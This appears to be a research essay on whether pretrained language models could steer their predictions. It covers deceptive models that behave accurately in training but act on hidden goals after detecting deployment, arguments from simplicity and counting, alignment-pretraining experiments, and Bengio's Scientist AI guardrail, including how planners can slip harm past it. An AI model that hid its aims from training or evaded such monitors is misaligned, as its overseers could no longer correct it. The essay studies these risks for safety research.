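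### Steering only in deployment

Suppose a model gives accurate probabilities whenever it is in training, but chooses outputs to influence the world whenever it detects that it is deployed. Its training loss is the same as that of a model that always gives accurate probabilities, apart from any increase due to the capacity the extra behaviour uses. Gradient descent does not penalise the attempts to influence the world directly, because they never occur in training.

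The model does not have to distinguish the two situations perfectly. If it mistook one training text in 10,000 for deployment and gave A a probability of 0.23 there, its average extra loss would be only 0.000045 bits per text. Bolder steering would increase the loss more, because logarithmic loss penalizes confident errors heavily. If the model gave A a probability of one in a million in those texts, the average extra loss would be about 0.0011 bits per text, more than 20 times as much.

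People disagree about whether pretrained models can recognise deployment. janus has claimed that larger models often become aware that they are generating text, because generated text drifts away from the kind of writing in the training data. Some readers were sceptical and asked for a reproducible demonstration in base models. Others reported the same experience but offered only anecdotal evidence. Hubinger and colleagues expect this kind of awareness to develop eventually, since knowing how developers collect data, or how other AI systems write, helps a little with prediction. However, web pages now contain a good deal of AI-written text, so such text is a less reliable sign of deployment.

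The second candidate may need only this recognition. Its aim doesn't have to extend beyond later tokens in the same passage, and it doesn't have to wait or pretend, because accurate prediction is already the best way to achieve that aim in training. Besides the recognition, the third candidate needs an aim that lasts from one parameter update to the next and a reason to delay pursuing it.

The 2019 paper illustrates both requirements with a robot on a small grid. Training rewards it for reaching the top-left corner, but its own goal is to reach the top-right one. It makes five runs, and training can change its goal only after the first two. If it goes to the top-right corner on its first run, training replaces its goal and it gets there only once. If it goes to the top-left corner twice and then switches, it reaches the top-right corner three times. Waiting is the better strategy only because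 the robot's goal extends to later runs and it can predict both that training would change that goal and when training will end.

Hubinger and colleagues think such a lasting aim is most likely to arise where training encourages it, for instance through tasks in which actions have permanent effects. Pretraining has no such tasks, but a model that learned to value accuracy might still value it without any time limit, as in Carlsmith's example of the gold coins.

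Carlsmith is not convinced that a model could protect its goals by playing along in training. Gradient descent would keep adjusting the model, and this may change its goals, particularly if they are tangled up with its skills. Many different hidden goals would also lead to the same good behaviour in training, so nothing would hold a particular goal in place, and it might drift. A language model's goals could still change after pretraining, because developers usually train it further.

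It is also unclear how training would produce such a model. Gradient descent takes small steps that reduce the loss, and Carlsmith sees this as a serious objection to accounts in which training gives hidden aims to a model that had none. The objection seems especially strong for pretraining, because a plain predictor is already trying to do what the third candidate would only pretend to do, so adding the pretence would not clearly reduce the loss.

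A model that predicts human planners must contain some machinery for planning. Hubinger and colleagues worry that training could repurpose this machinery, especially during reinforcement learning, when the model may have to write only as one helpful assistant instead of as every kind of writer. Training might then keep the assistant's planning and discard the general predictor.

### The argument from simplicity

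If several models fit the training data equally well, something else must determine which one training finds. A common suggestion is that gradient descent favours simple solutions. Carlsmith finds this most plausible because a simpler method leaves more parameters free for other uses. He also cites evidence that neural networks are more likely to represent simple functions even before training.

Simplicity can favour deceptive models when developers want something complicated. A model trained to satisfy human preferences would have to store a lot of information about those preferences. A deceptive model could store a simple goal and infer, when needed, what its trainers wanted to see.

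The 2023 paper argues that prediction is different. Any model that predicts text well already needs detailed knowledge of the world, so what matters is how much complexity a goal adds to that knowledge. The goal of predicting the next token accurately adds very little, which makes it about as simple as the simplest long-term goal, so a deceptive model has no clear advantage.

A predictor also needs to represent what it is predicting. Hubinger and colleagues use "camera" to mean the process that turns the world into data. For a language model, this includes people writing web pages and developers collecting and filtering them. The training text does not fully determine how the model should extend this process to new cases. Suppose a prompt looks like a news article from 2040. The model could predict what a real website would publish that year, or what a person writing in 2022 would invent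 for such an article. Both rules might give the same predictions on all the training text.

A predictor has to store a rule for how its data is collected from the world. A deceptive model would not need one, because it could choose whichever interpretation of the data best served its goal. But it would need a way to measure success at that goal, such as counting paperclips, in any world it might encounter. Hubinger and colleagues think the likelihood of deception depends mainly on whether the rule or the measure is simpler, and suggest making data collection as straightforward as possible to favor the predictor.

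Carlsmith doubts that differences of this kind are large enough to matter. If 1% of a trillion-parameter model stores 10,000 complicated concepts, such as honesty, each concept takes up a million parameters on average. Even if a deceptive model's goal needed only one parameter, having that goal instead of a complicated one would save less than a millionth of the network's parameters.

The real saving would be smaller still, because a good predictor needs the concept of honesty anyway and would only have to add a pointer marking that concept as its goal. If the model kept its concepts in a numbered list, a pointer to item 15 would take 4 binary digits and a pointer to item 125,355 would take 17. Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning a deceptive model has to do outweighs any saving of this kind.

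He also says he is confused about why Hubinger considers next-token error an importantly simpler goal than reward. If goals differ as little in complexity as he estimates, simplicity gives little reason to expect a deceptive model and little assurance that pretraining will produce a plain predictor.

### The argument from counting

Another argument is based on the number of goals that would lead to good performance. Only a few goals lead directly to accurate prediction, but a model could value paperclips, staples or almost anything else over the long term and still predict well while it waited for a chance to pursue that goal. There seem to be far more possible models with such long-term goals, so one might expect training to find one of them.

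Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not accept it as it stands, because it assumes that training is equally likely to select any of the models. Training may favor some models over others, in which case counting them is a poor guide to which one it will select. Similarly, if a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one but Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants is a poor guide to where he will eat.

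He also shows how quickly selection can overcome a large imbalance in numbers. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ deceptive goals for every non-deceptive one, and each step of gradient descent could halve the possibilities, a hundred steps would be enough to cancel the imbalance. He understands that a very large training run may involve more than a million steps. But this works only if the models differ in a way that training can detect. Two models that make identical predictions have the same prediction loss, so the hundred halvings would have to come from indirect effects, such as the capacity that a hidden goal uses or occasional mistakes about when to act.

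Carlsmith relies on what he calls a hazy counting argument, which he admits is informal and unprincipled. He argues that many different goals could produce a deceptive model, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think training avoids those goals.

His overall estimate, which he calls a gut number, is about 25%. It applies to a model that has coherent goals, understands its situation, and is somewhat more capable than people. He also assumes that developers pretrained the model and then used reinforcement learning from human feedback on varied, long, real-world tasks. The estimate does not cover pretraining alone, for which a lower figure seems reasonable.

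### How much the loss explains

All these arguments try to infer what a model is like from how developers trained it. In an online debate over whether language models are best understood as simulators, one critic objected that having a "prediction objective" does not explain the behaviour of large models well. He imagined another objective that also rewarded prediction but required a long chain of internal reasoning for each answer. He guessed that it would produce general problem-solving and means-end reasoning, unlike what we see in models such as GPT-4. He thought the short-sightedness of the training signal explained much more than the fact that it rewards prediction.

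One reply was that the training signal is less short-sighted than he had assumed, since gradients from later tokens reach earlier positions through attention. He accepted that he had overstated the point. Another participant questioned whether training transfers its objective to the model. On this view, gradient descent fits a function to the text, and there is no reason to expect that function to have low loss as a goal.

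The curve-fitting reply weakens the case for the second candidate. If training does not pass its objective on to the model, then rewarding accuracy is no reason to expect the model to value it. But the reply does not show that the first candidate is correct. Many curves pass through the same points and differ elsewhere, and training does not test a model on situations outside its data. Similarly, janus told a reader that training incentives do not strictly constrain what a model computes. janus knew of no convincing argument that a model would come to care about the effects of its predictions, but did not think current knowledge could rule it out.

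### The predictor and its characters

A model can write a character who pursues an aim without sharing that aim, as when it predicts the words of a courtier who wants the throne. The character's aims are easier to mistake for the model's when the character is an AI. Suppose the training data includes stories about an AI that behaves well in the laboratory and seizes power after its release. Given a prompt that describes such an AI after its release, an accurate predictor will write that it seizes power. The output would look like that of a model that had waited for deployment to seize power, although the predictor was only continuing the story.

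A character that a model predicts can also be aware of the model's situation. Hubinger and colleagues suggest describing a model's situation to it and asking what a person would do in response. The model would need to predict someone who understands that situation, but it would not need to apply that understanding to itself.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply this distinction to commercial assistants. They propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the language model is like an actor or author, and users talk to one of its characters. This may explain a good deal about how assistants behave. But the comparison doesn't settle whether the language model has aims of its own, because real authors usually do and a predictor may not.

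The model's abilities can also exceed those of the people it predicts. Suppose a web page lists 8,633 followed by its prime factors, 89 and 97. The writer only had to multiply the primes, but the model has to factor 8,633 to predict them, which is harder. Some of the model's problem-solving is therefore not part of any character, and studying the characters alone would not show what purpose it might serve.

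### Changing what the training text says about AI

If a model learns how AI systems behave from its training text, changing that text should change the characters it produces. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by comparing four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary text and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

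They then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and asked it 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with two possible actions. The bad action, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources, was always one that would help with many different goals. The synthetic documents described situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions, but not the other 1,503. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the bad action.

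| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect even on questions without matching documents, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular questions. The bad examples had a small effect that did not extend to new situations. Adding good examples also worked better than removing discussion of AI.

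Tice and colleagues call these effects self-fulfilling alignment and misalignment. The training text was fixed and no model gained anything by influencing it, so they differ from a forecast that changes its own outcome. The first candidate would behave just as these models did, because an accurate predictor should expect an AI assistant to behave well if most AI systems in its training text do. The third candidate could give the same answers while it waited. So the experiment shows that text about AI shapes the character, but we can learn almost nothing from it about the predictor's aims.

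Part of the effect remained after all four models went through instruction tuning and preference training. When prompted to act as a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model with bad examples also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training. They trained each model only once, used simple two-choice questions, and did not test the reinforcement learning that developers now use to teach reasoning.

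Other researchers are trying to build the desired character into pretraining more directly. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes adding first-person reflections on values to about 10% of the training documents, then using conversations to link that persona to the assistant. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports mixed evidence on adding such documents between pretraining and later training. In one study the effects lasted through reinforcement learning, but in another they were weaker when the model had to resist active pressure. These methods may make assistants safer, but a better character would not necessarily remove any aims the predictor might have of its own.

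### A direct test of steering

Tice and colleagues tested what a model predicts an AI assistant will do. A direct test would have to check whether a purely pretrained model changes its predictions because of what they will cause.

The A and B example suggests a way to do this. Researchers could train two base models on ordinary text mixed with artificial documents, 60% of which begin with A. For the first model, the text after A would be hard to predict and the text after B would be easy. For the second model, they would swap the two. A plain predictor should give A a probability of 0.6 in both cases. A model that steered towards predictable text would give A less than 0.6 in the first case and more in the second.

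The researchers would run this comparison on documents that resemble the training data, and again on documents with signs of deployment, such as a long passage the model had plainly generated itself. They could read the probabilities from the model's output, so they would not need to generate thousands of texts to detect a small lean. They would have to repeat the test with many kinds of document, because a lean in one unfamiliar context could be an ordinary error. If the lean reversed whenever the easy branch switched letters, it would be hard to explain as a general preference for one letter. The documents should also contain no AI characters, because otherwise the model might only be predicting what an AI that steers would write.

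Small models would take little compute to test, but they might be unable to recognise deployment, so a negative result would be weak evidence about larger ones. Even with a large model, the test would mainly detect the second candidate. A model whose goal was to make paperclips would have no particular reason to favour predictable text, so it might pass.

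## Attempts to guarantee a predictor with no stake in outcomes

Behavioural tests can catch some kinds of steering in a finished model, but they cannot show that it has no aims. Some researchers therefore want to design training so that it is very unlikely to produce a model with aims of its own. The most developed design is Scientist AI, from Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) proposed it without equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) then gave a mathematical argument for its central part, the Predictor.

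The Predictor should be able to forecast anything, including the effects of its own forecasts, without having a stake in what happens. Its designers hope that scientists will use it for research and that developers will use it as a guardrail to check what other AI systems propose to do.

### From predicting words to judging claims

Ordinary pretraining is already consequence-blind when its text is fixed. In *The Scientist AI*, an overview from Bengio's organisation LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) accept that a model of human text is not goal-directed as a predictor. They worry about what it learns to imitate, because people write to persuade and to get things done. The design therefore targets the simulated characters as well as the predictor.

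One approach starts with a program that turns each source in the training data into a true record. The program marks measurements, results of computations and proven statements as facts, and records nearly everything else as a claim that someone made at a certain time and place. For example, it would record "The Earth is flat" as a sentence that a flat-Earth society published, which is true even though the sentence itself is false.

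The Predictor then estimates how likely a statement is to be true, instead of which word comes next. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, give the example of a company that calls its product safe. Suppose that 60% of such products are safe, and that companies claim safety for 95% of the safe ones and 80% of the unsafe ones. A language model predicting whether a company will make this claim should give a probability of 0.57 + 0.32 = 0.89. Once the company has made the claim, the Predictor should give the product a 0.57/0.89 = 64% chance of being safe.

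Nobody observes the truth of most claims, so the system has to infer it during training. Whenever the training data contains someone's claim that X, the system must include "X is true" among the possible explanations for why they said it. Bengio and colleagues expect this to work because one fact can explain what many people say, but they list it as an assumption to test.

The training target is a Bayesian posterior. The system begins with a prior, P₀, which gives a probability to every possible account of how the world works, and favours shorter accounts. It then reweights the accounts by how well they explain a fixed dataset, Dₙ. The right answer to the question "how likely is y, given x?" is

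Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

The training loss, J, must be zero for this posterior and positive for every other predictor. Ordinary pretraining loss lacks this property, since two models with the same loss can behave differently in contexts that the data never covers. A predictor that was accurate in training and tried to influence outcomes only in deployment would have a positive J, provided that its deployed answers belonged to the family of questions that J covers. J would therefore constrain much of the behavior that the prediction loss does not. However, the paper lists properties that J must have but gives no formula for it, and real training could check only a sample of the questions.

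The Predictor also starts from random parameters rather than a pretrained language model. Fornasiere and colleagues reason that neither a random network nor the ideal posterior has coherent goals, so the danger is that the network might acquire them during training. Experiments that start from a language model could still show whether the method improves honesty or accuracy, but the safety argument would not cover them.

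The Predictor can still imitate people on request. If it predicts well, a user could recover ordinary next-token probabilities by asking which words a given person would write next. Fornasiere and colleagues would guard against this with an access rule rather than through training, letting the public ask only factual questions and none about what people or other agents would do.

### What consequence-invariance requires

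Under Requirement 3.36 of the 2026 paper, the objective, the update rule and the rule for choosing a checkpoint may not contain a signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of its deployed answers. The ticket agency that kept the forecaster with the lowest loss in its own city would break this rule. Training may still score forecasts about the effects of an action, because it scores them against the posterior. Developers may add observations of what a deployed forecast caused to the data for a later training run, but not the current one.

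Requirement 3.28 covers the Predictor's own answers. Let Q be the trained Predictor and Q̃ the answers that the system releases. Training must teach Q to answer questions of the form

Q(y | x, do(Q̃(a | b) = q)),

which means "how likely is y, given x, if the system releases the answer q to the question about a given b?" The word "do" marks the answer as an intervention from outside, not as evidence. In the concert example, a forecast of 0.9 might suggest that the band is popular, because forecasters usually have reasons for what they announce. Under "do", the announcement is no evidence about the band and matters only through its effect on buyers. When training simulates the effects of a released answer, no learning signal may pass back through that answer into Q.

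The 2025 proposal was to forecast a world in which the AI does not exist or has no influence. The newer version is more useful because it can predict what its answers would cause. Fornasiere and colleagues call accurately evaluating questions about these effects an open problem.

A ban on explicit signals might still miss subtler ones, so Section 5.1 of the 2026 paper adds a definition based on symmetry. Let σ be any relabelling of possible worlds that leaves the past and the prior probability of every event unchanged. For example, σ could swap heads and tails in tomorrow's toss of a fair coin. Let σQ be the predictor that answers each question as Q answers the relabelled question.

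- A predictor is consequence-invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every σ.
- An objective is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ) for every σ.
- A training process is consequence-invariant if ν(σQₜ | σQₜ₋₁) = ν(Qₜ | Qₜ₋₁) for every σ, where ν gives the probability of each update.

Requirement 5.4 applies the definition to the objective and the training process, but not to the Predictor during training, because a partly trained network makes lopsided mistakes. The paper proves that the posterior itself is invariant.

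One of its examples shows what invariance would prevent. A number z goes up or down by 1 at each step, and the chance of going up equals the published forecast, as long as that forecast is between 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in this range is therefore correct, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the predictor publishes. A predictor could steer z toward 10 by announcing 0.75 whenever z is below 10 and 0.25 whenever it is above. This predictor is not invariant, because it announces 0.75 at both 5 and −5. The situation is the same if we swap up with down and z with −z, so an invariant predictor's forecasts at those two points must add up to 1.

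Invariance does not rule out a predictor that steers towards zero, which would announce 0.25 at 5 and 0.75 at −5. These add up to 1, so the predictor satisfies the requirement. Invariance rules out a preference only if some relabelling swaps the preferred outcome for another. The example also depends on giving every possible forecast rule the same prior probability. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also say that they have not fully worked out how the symmetry relates to the ban on explicit signals, and that outsiders would struggle to verify the requirement from a model's behaviour.

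### The bound on dangerous predictors

Even a well-designed training process could produce a bad predictor by chance. To bound the probability of this, the designers first specify a harmful event, H, such as the system escaping human control. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of H, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of H. A rise in p from 0.1% to 0.2% adds about 0.69 to the log-odds. If the increase in log-odds reaches a threshold α, the system withholds the answer.

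A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it, even with this check, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. The paper groups predictors into narrow bands by training loss and defines two quantities.

- **R_shell** is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band when training begins, with networks drawn at random.
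- **C_bad** limits how far training can multiply that fraction. In every band and at every step, the dangerous fraction among trained predictors is at most C_bad times the fraction in the same band at the start.

The theorem is that, at every training step,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

In each band, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C_bad times its starting value, and no starting value exceeds R_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average of these fractions, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell.

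As an invented example, suppose that one predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band and that training can multiply this fraction by at most 1,000. The chance of a dangerous result is then at most one in a million. If training could multiply the fraction by a billion, the bound would be 1, which rules nothing out. The theorem formally requires only that C_bad be finite, so meeting its condition doesn't make the bound small.

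| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| The Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved from the definitions |
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Proved, given that C_bad exists |
| R_shell is small | Argued informally |
| C_bad is small | Argued informally |
| Training approaches the posterior on the questions people ask | Assumed |
| The posterior itself would be safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |

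The guardrail checks one answer at a time, so small risks can add up over many answers. If each of 1,000 answers added 0.01 to the log-odds of H and the effects accumulated, the total would be 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues say developers would have to establish separately that the whole deployment is safe.

The definition of "dangerous" also uses the posterior's probabilities. If the data contain too little information about a hazard, a predictor could match the posterior perfectly and count as safe but still cause harm. The paper excludes both such mistakes and deliberate misuse from its scope.

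A weaker result holds even if C_bad is not small. If training approaches the posterior, and the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place, the Predictor becomes safe in the limit of unlimited computation. The bound is meant to cover the imperfect predictors that developers would have in practice.

### Are dangerous predictors rare at every loss level?

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm needs many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that slowly damages 100 users, with 100 critical turns in each user's conversations. The Predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns in the dangerous direction. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the fraction that made them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

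An appendix supports this with a geometric argument. Each predictor's errors can be represented as an arrow in a space with one direction for each independent way of being wrong. If there were a million directions, 100 of them harmful, and arrows were equally likely to point any way, the harmful directions would account for an average of 0.01% of an arrow's squared length. The appendix's formula gives a probability below e⁻¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ that they would account for 1% or more.

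Both calculations depend on errors being spread out, but errors in a neural network often share a cause. A network that had learned to treat flattery as harmless could misjudge all 10,000 turns for that reason alone. If one network in 10,000 at the same loss had learned this, R_shell would be at least 0.0001. Bengio and colleagues do not claim that errors are independent, and they say the geometric argument can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the loss. They argue that a systematic misreading should be inconsistent with the Predictor's other answers, such as those about paraphrases and contradictions, and so raise its loss. This is plausible for crude mistakes, but a higher loss only moves the Predictor to a different loss band, and R_shell is determined by the worst band.

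Ignorance may be a bigger problem than coordination. A predictor that gave every question the same answer would predict no added harm from releasing anything, so a guardrail with a positive α would withhold nothing. The predictor's own answers might be too useless to hurt anyone, but if developers applied the same rule to another AI system's actions, the guardrail would approve them all. Untrained networks often behave roughly this way, so R_shell might be close to 1 for a harm that another agent is trying to cause. An absolute limit on predicted harm would help, because the guardrail would then block everything when a network starts near 50% on every question.

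R_shell would be hard to measure directly because random networks almost never predict well, so sampling them at random would yield too few accurate predictors to estimate what fraction is dangerous. The paper suggests using sampling methods from statistical physics. It also suggests searching for dangerous predictors within narrow loss bands, which could refute a claim that R_shell is small but could not confirm one.

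### Could training concentrate on them by accident?

Consequence-invariance matters most for C_bad. Bengio and colleagues argue that training does not directly favor dangerous predictors, because no training signal depends on the effects of deployment. Training could concentrate on them only if danger happened to correlate with something that does affect training, such as the size of the gradients or the curvature of the loss.

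The simplicity argument discussed earlier concerns a correlation of this kind. If it were right, C_bad could be large even though no score depended on what a network's goals led it to do. Thirty doublings multiply a fraction by about a billion, enough to cancel the rarity in the invented example. However, a hidden goal uses capacity, which would lower C_bad, and consequence-invariance does not determine which effect is stronger.

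The appendix proposes a useful check, in which researchers would take many predictors with nearly the same loss, label some of them dangerous using a stand-in measure, and test whether gradients or curvature predict the labels. If they did, C_bad could be large. The reliability of the result would depend on how well the stand-in measure tracks actual danger.

### Knowledge that the Predictor does not report

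A network can contain information that its answers leave out. For example, it might represent internally that a software patch opens a security hole, yet give a low probability that it does. Researchers call the problem of getting such information out "eliciting latent knowledge".

Scientist AI is meant to reduce this gap with an Explainer, which proposes plain-language statements relevant to a question. The Predictor assigns each statement a probability, and the system can average over the statements to reach its answer. Training also uses these statements, so an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should raise the loss.

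Bengio and colleagues admit that this is only a partial solution, since a network may hold information that it can't express in words. They argue that the safety bound still holds, because a hidden planner could do harm only through a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, and such patterns are rare. This argument is consistent, but it makes the bound depend even more on R_shell being small.

### Agents built around the Predictor

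Companies mostly want systems that act. In April 2026 Bengio told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that the Predictor could become the core of an agent. A surrounding program, called a scaffold, would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal, then act on those estimates. He said the same kind of mathematics would give this agent similar guarantees. The formal paper, dated July, leaves agentic scaffolds to future work. It also warns that training the Predictor itself on the results of its actions would bring back the pressure the design is meant to exclude.

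The guardrail is more likely to fail when a scaffold searches through many plans. Suppose the Predictor wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000, with independent errors. If the scaffold tries 1,000 harmful plans that would each achieve the goal, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. This can happen even if the Predictor has no aims, because the search finds its mistakes. The 2026 paper excludes adversarial questions from its analysis, but a strong planner could generate them without any intent to deceive.

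Lu and Bengio treat the Predictor as one of several safeguards, which is more cautious than relying on the bound alone. Their design also limits an agent's tools and permissions through separate controls, verifies its actions with independent programs, and runs monitoring where the agent can't reach it.

### Criticism and results so far

Heitzig sees his work as complementary to Scientist AI, but he objects to the discretion it allows when a question has several fixed points. The scaffold must then choose one, and Bengio and colleagues allow any explicit, audited rule, including a preference for the forecast with the lowest predicted harm. In the earlier example of the newspaper and the bank runs, a scaffold with that preference would publish 10% rather than 60% or 90%. This would steer the outcome, although people chose the rule and can inspect it. Heitzig's set-valued answers would remove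 the choice. He also suggests using sets in the guardrail, which could approve an action, block it, or refer it to a person when the range of harm estimates is too wide.

Wiblin reports broader doubts among critics, who think the approach would be less solid in practice than on paper and may arrive too late to matter. He also asked Bengio why AI companies had not invested in the idea if, as Bengio believes, it would make models more capable. Bengio answered that he had not yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps the companies focused on small changes to their current methods. The mathematics has since appeared, which weakens the first explanation.

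Evidence from working systems would help most, but neither the formal paper nor Lu and Bengio report experiments, and Fornasiere and colleagues described the work in March 2026 as still under way. The formal paper gives no complete algorithm for turning sources into records. It does propose tests for its assumptions about language, such as checking whether a model answers differently when asked if a claim is true and when asked if someone made it. According to Wiblin, LawZero had raised about $35 million by April, while a full-scale model would cost billions.

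### Other ways to make a predictor myopic

Blocking gradients between positions, as in myopic descent, is meant only to produce value myopia, so it does not stop forecasts from changing the data used to score them.

Lonely Causal Decision Theory (LCDT) is a rule for how an agent chooses. An agent that follows it assumes that its present action cannot affect any other agent's decisions or its own later ones. An LCDT forecaster would choose its concert forecast as though no buyer could react to it, so it would have no reason to manipulate buyers or to help its future self. The model itself would be blind to consequences, but only to those that pass through an agent's decisions, so it could still value its effects on a machine. Because LCDT is not a training method, someone would still have to train a model that really follows it.

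| Approach | Sense of myopia it aims at | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking gradients between positions | Value myopia | Training |
| LCDT | Consequence-blindness towards agents' decisions | The model's choices |
| Scientist AI | Consequence-blindness | Training, with a bound meant to carry it over to the model |

All three approaches allow a model to reason about the future. The Scientist AI Predictor has to do this more than most, because it must work out what its own answers would cause. An LCDT agent instead avoids manipulating people by falsely assuming that its decisions can't influence them.
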